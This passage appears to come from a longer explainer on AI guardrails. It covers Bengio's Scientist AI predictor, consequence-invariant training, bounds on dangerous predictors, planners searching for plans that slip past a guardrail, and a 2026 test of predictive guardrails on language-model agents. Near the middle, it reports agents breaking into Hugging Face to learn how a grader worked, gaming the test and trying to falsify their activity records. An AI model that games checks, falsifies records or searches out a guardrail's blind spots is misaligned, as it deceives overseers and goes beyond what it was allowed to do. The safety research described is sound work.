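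One of the earlier applications, a project called SAILS, comes closer to modelling the physical world. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now developing and testing tools with industrial partners. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. In those systems, a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller would be certified together.

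## Scientist AI and predictors trained without a stake in outcomes

A safety proof requires a world model that people can write down or audit, and nobody can supply one for most of what a powerful AI might do. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, proposes learning the model from data and training it so that it has no incentive to mislead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system *Scientist AI*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions by weighing those theories. It estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. Scientists could use it for research, including research on building more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail, a trusted predictor that checks the actions an AI agent plans before the agent takes them.

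Bengio and colleagues trace dangerous goals in current AI to two sources. Language models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards their outputs for their effects, for example on the people who rate them. Scientist AI's training would avoid both. They also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

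In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out requirements for the predictor and proves theorems about any system that meets them. They did not build such a system, and the paper contains no experiments.

### From text to a guarded prediction

The pipeline begins by rewriting the training data. When a document contains a claim, the dataset records only that someone made it. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company's statement that its product is safe becomes a record that the company said so on a particular date, which leaves open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues call this step *epistemic contextualisation*, and they specify what it must achieve but don't give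 an algorithm for it.

Most records will then be claims, so the predictor needs a way to learn about facts. A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might explain each record. If a porter wrote that the corridor was clear, one of those statements must be "the corridor was clear". The predictor gives this statement a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the statement helps explain the data. A single fact about the corridor can explain several porters' notes, a sensor reading and a late delivery, whereas a theory about what porters tend to write has to explain each note separately. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the best explanations to rely on facts, but they list this as an assumption that engineers should test.

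This is also their partial answer to the vault example, in which a network might report what people would believe instead of what it has inferred. Here, the question of what people would believe is worded differently from the question of what is true, so a user can ask for the fact itself. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the network cannot put into words could stay hidden.

The predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*. It starts from a *prior*, P₀, which gives every possible theory of the world some initial probability and favours simpler theories. It then updates on the dataset D:

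P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The trained predictor Q(y | x) approximates the probability that y is true given x. Bengio and colleagues call Q honest if it does so without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the computation too short.

The posterior retains uncertainty that other methods lose. When the porters' logs contained ten corridor trips, all of which happened to be clear, every network in an ensemble learned to predict a clear corridor. A Bayesian who initially considers every blockage rate equally likely would still give the next trip a 1 in 12 chance of meeting a trolley, which is high enough to send the robot through the courtyard.

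Finally, a scaffold of ordinary program code decides what to do with the predictions. Lu and Bengio describe one that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the scaffold compares these estimates with fixed limits. In the formal version, the guardrail compares releasing an output with releasing nothing. It uses *log-odds*, written logit(p), which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a harm H, it allows the output only if

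logit Q(H | output released) − logit Q(H | nothing released) < α

For rare harms, an increase of 1 in the log-odds makes the harm about 2.7 times as likely. The scaffold may pursue a goal, but programmers write that goal down and auditors can read it.

### Consequence-invariant training

Training is *consequence-invariant* if nothing in it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects its answers have when people use them. The rule covers predicted and desired effects as well as real ones. It also applies to choosing between saved versions of the network, so developers may not keep the version whose forecasts turned out best after release.

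The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for assigning the wrong probability to a medicine shortage, but not for causing the shortage. If engineers later observe the effects of its answers, they may add those observations to a larger dataset and start a new training run. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor trained this way *disinterested*.

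### Predictions that affect what they predict

Suppose a hospital publishes a weekly forecast of the probability that a medicine will run out. If the forecast is above 50 percent, the wards hoard the medicine and it runs out 98 percent of the time. Otherwise it runs out 20 percent of the time. Forecasts of 98 and 20 percent would both be correct. If developers trained the predictor on the errors of its published forecasts, training would favor the 98 percent forecast, because hoarding makes the outcome easier to predict. The predictor would learn to cause shortages even though its objective rewards only accuracy.

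The 2025 proposal would avoid this by asking what would happen if the predictor did not exist or had no influence on the world. That removes the incentive, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. The formal version treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. It looks for a forecast q that remains correct after its own publication:

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

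In the example, 0.98 and 0.20 both satisfy this equation, and the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast satisfies the equation. Suppose staff clear the corridor whenever the predicted chance of a blockage is above 5 percent. Any forecast above 5 percent will then be too high because staff will clear the corridor, and any other forecast will be too low because they won't. In that case, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation.

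The choice of forecast influences what happens in the hospital, so the system still has goals, but the design has moved them from the network into the rule.

Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance using every relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ, so swapping two equally likely futures cannot change its value. The honest posterior has the same symmetry.

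In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent comes true because the marker responds to it. A predictor could steer the marker towards +5 by forecasting that a step right is more likely when the marker is left of +5, and that a step left is more likely when it is right of +5, and every forecast would be accurate. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer towards +5 from both sides, because it must push equally hard in the opposite direction at the mirror-image position. It can still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse.

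### The bound on dangerous predictors

Consequence-invariant training could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They measure this increase with the ideal posterior, not with the predictor's own estimates. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

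probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among all the predictors that random initialisation could produce, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any narrow band of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This bound holds because the overall probability is an average over the bands, and the probability within each band is at most C × R.

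The case for a small R assumes that the harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users occurs only if the guardrail misses the danger in 100 messages to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

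Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that the mistakes are independent. If they are not, the number could be completely different. For example, if one misunderstanding, such as reading flattery as kindness, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be 1 percent. They reply that a systematic misunderstanding must also happen to serve the harm, and should conflict with other things the predictor has learned. Those conditions make such a failure less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

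Consequence-invariance should keep C small. Training favours predictors that fit the data, with no signal about which of them would cause harm. It could make dangerous predictors more common only if they happened to share some feature that training favours for other reasons. This argument seems plausible and supports the theorem's assumption that C is limited, but it doesn't prove it.

Neither number can be computed directly. Random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so sampling them gives little information about the bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest that testers search those bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

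The paper also gives a simpler result that does not depend on the premise about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so guarded use of the predictor becomes as safe as guarded use of the posterior. This result does not cover a predictor whose training stops early.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns harmful goals that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation. If a robot hits a patient after one wrong forecast, the theorem does not apply, because that harm needs no coordination. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, queries designed to cause wrong predictions, and interactions between several predictors.

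The safety argument also measures danger by the posterior, which may be wrong. If nothing in the data suggests that the corridor floor becomes slippery when wet, the posterior will underestimate that risk. Only more data can correct this error, because more computation just brings the predictor closer to the same posterior.

The paper's last major exclusion is the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor. These scaffolds are planners that use its forecasts, so the theorem does not cover whether trust in the predictions carries over to the planner's actions.

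### Searching for plans that pass the guardrail

A disinterested predictor used as a guardrail will not tailor its mistakes to suit a harmful plan, which is an advantage over a guardrail that might share the agent's goals. But the planner can still find those mistakes by searching. It proposes plans, discards those the predictor rejects, and carries out the best of the rest. Any harmful plan that gets through is one whose harm the predictor has underestimated, as in the optimiser's curse.

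Suppose each fast but reckless route raises the log-odds of an injury by 6, which takes the risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 250. The guardrail rejects any plan with a predicted increase of 3 or more. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A reckless route passes only if the predictor underestimates the increase by more than 3, which happens about once in 740 cases. If the planner tries 1,000 such routes, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one passes, and the planner will then choose a reckless route because it is fast.

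Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin to allow for the predictor's errors. Lowering the limit from 3 to 1 cuts the chance that any of the 1,000 routes passes to about 1 in 3,500. With a million routes, the chance would rise to 25 percent, and the stricter limit also rejects 16 percent of harmless plans. The margin helps much less if the errors have heavy tails. If the posterior does not account for the hazard at all, the same error affects every route and a moderate margin may not help.

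They justify the margin statistically. With high probability over the queries that the system receives in use, the predictor's answer is close to the posterior, though they note that it may still be overconfident on rare queries. A planner searches for plans that pass, so it can make rare queries common. As with conformal bounds, the plan it selects may be one of the few that the predictor gets wrong.

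They also recommend that the system abstain when it is very uncertain. This helps when the predictor detects its own uncertainty and doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a robot that can stop. They acknowledge that an agent needs a safe default action when doing nothing is unsafe. Abstaining also protects less if the planner can propose another plan after each rejection, because it can keep searching until one is accepted. Limiting the number of attempts would restrict this search.

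Small risks can also add up across plans that the guardrail correctly approves. If 100 plans each raised the log-odds of an injury by 0.05 and the increases added together, the odds would rise about 148-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the total risk, and suggest giving the system a risk budget covering all its outputs.

Lu and Bengio describe the incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated grader worked and make their results look legitimate. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers in a security test and believed the grader would inspect their activity records, but it checked only the answers. Some agents also tested ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. Even an honest guardrail would be basing its predictions on false evidence if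 it read such records.

Lu and Bengio therefore want other controls around the predictor, including limits on the agent's permissions, independent verification, and monitoring that the agent cannot detect or alter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues from cryptographic assumptions that filters weaker than the system they check cannot reliably catch everything harmful. The Scientist AI proposal also requires a guardrail to match the intelligence of the system it oversees.

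### A bound over every plausible theory

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), offers a guarantee that does hold under the planner's search. It considers a set of theories, one of which is true, and the risk each theory assigns to an action. Averaging these estimates may understate the risk, because the false theories can outweigh the true one. Taking the highest estimate never understates the risk, but a single absurd theory could then block every action. The paper therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

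To find those theories, rank all of them by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the guardrail limit above.) If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

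The proof relies on a limit to how unlikely unlucky data can make the true theory look. The chance that the theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory remains among the plausible ones.

Suppose there are three theories of how often trolleys block the corridor, all equally likely at first, and a blocked delivery counts as harm.

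| Theory of the corridor | Chance of a blockage | Probability after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Usually clear | 1% | 90% |
| Sometimes blocked | 10% | 9% |
| Often blocked | 50% | 1% |

The average estimate of the risk is 2.3 percent. For a guarantee that holds with 90 percent probability, α can be 0.03, which keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 10 percent. For 99 percent, α has to be below about 0.0033, which brings back the third theory and raises the bound to 50 percent.

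The inequality holds for all actions and all times at once, so a planner cannot break it by comparing more plans. Guaranteed safe AI gets the same benefit from a sound world model. Both guarantees require the truth to be among the possibilities considered. The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses the predictor's single, averaged probability, so it lacks this protection against a planner that compares more plans.

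The protection can make a system extremely cautious. The true theory had a prior of a third in the example with three theories, but in a realistic collection its prior might be one in a million. A 99 percent guarantee would then need an α below one in a hundred million. Some theory that meets such a lenient standard will probably predict disaster from almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that could be on or off, and its average payout was the number of its active features that matched a hidden list. The agent learned the list from noisy payouts. Any payout above a set level made the machine explode and ended the game, so an agent seeking high payouts had a reason to choose dangerous arms. A guardrail vetoed arms whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit. They ran 10,000 games of at most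 25 rounds each.

With α close to 0, the guardrail vetoed almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. So in this experiment, caution about individual theories had no clear advantage at the settings where the agent was still useful.

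Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when its limit was a 10 percent risk of death per action. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93 percent chance of dying.

An overall test can mislead. At high values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk in most cases, but it usually underestimated it for arms with a true 50 percent chance of exploding. The overestimates came mainly from safer arms, where they mattered less.

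The paper also considers a system that learns about harm from records. The records might show harm itself or only what the sensors register as harm. These two theories make the same predictions until someone tampers with the sensors, so earlier data can't separate them. With a small enough α, both remain plausible until the first tampering, so the guardrail can block it if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

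Nobody can do these calculations exactly for theories of the real world, so engineers would have to train a network to estimate the bound. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in that network, but they leave the problem open.

### Predictive guardrails on language-model agents

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested guardrails of this general kind with current agents in 2026, comparing three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could consult a predictor about an action but was free to ignore the prediction. In the third, the predictor checked each relevant action, and the agent had to revise any action the predictor blocked. In the main tests, the agent and the predictor were copies of the same language model.

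Four models worked on office tasks, which had rules about which tools, files and information the agent could use, and on household tasks in a simulated home. The table compares results without predictions to results with compulsory checks. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the percentage of household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

| Model | Office: keeping the rules | Office: completing the task | Household: safe success |
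|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

With compulsory checks, all four models followed the rules better in the office, although two of them completed noticeably less work. In the household, only Gemini became safer. The checks meant the models had to process 6.3 times as much text in the office and 3.2 times as much in the household.

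Optional advice had little effect, slightly improving rule-keeping for two models and worsening it for the other two. The agents asked for advice in 25 to 47 percent of office tasks and at most 16 percent of household tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in household tasks, yet its rate of safe success there was 5.5 percentage points lower than without the option. Differences of that size may therefore be due to chance or to the mere presence of an extra tool.

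The researchers also tested predictors separately on recorded runs, asking them to judge risks up to six actions ahead. Several models missed many more risks when judging beyond the next action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Most actions are harmless, so a predictor can score well by rarely giving a warning.

In further tests with Qwen on the office tasks, the researchers kept the predictor's verdicts but replaced its explanations with unrelated text. Rule-keeping rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the verdicts, so that the guardrail blocked actions rated safe and allowed those rated risky, rule-keeping rose to 90.1 but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets so little done probably has fewer chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is weak evidence that the predictions help.

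In one test, the researchers replaced the predictor with real trials, running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checking the result against the rules. The rule-keeping score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions, and the task-completion score was 78.3. Accurate knowledge of each action's immediate result did not prevent later violations. Favourable forecasts could also lead agents to stop checking. In one run with optional advice, an agent published its work after a forecast of zero risk without further verification.

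These predictors were ordinary language models, so the results do not show how well a Scientist AI predictor would perform. It might recognise distant risks that these models missed. But the agents in the trial runs broke rules even though the predictions about the next step had no errors for a better predictor to correct.
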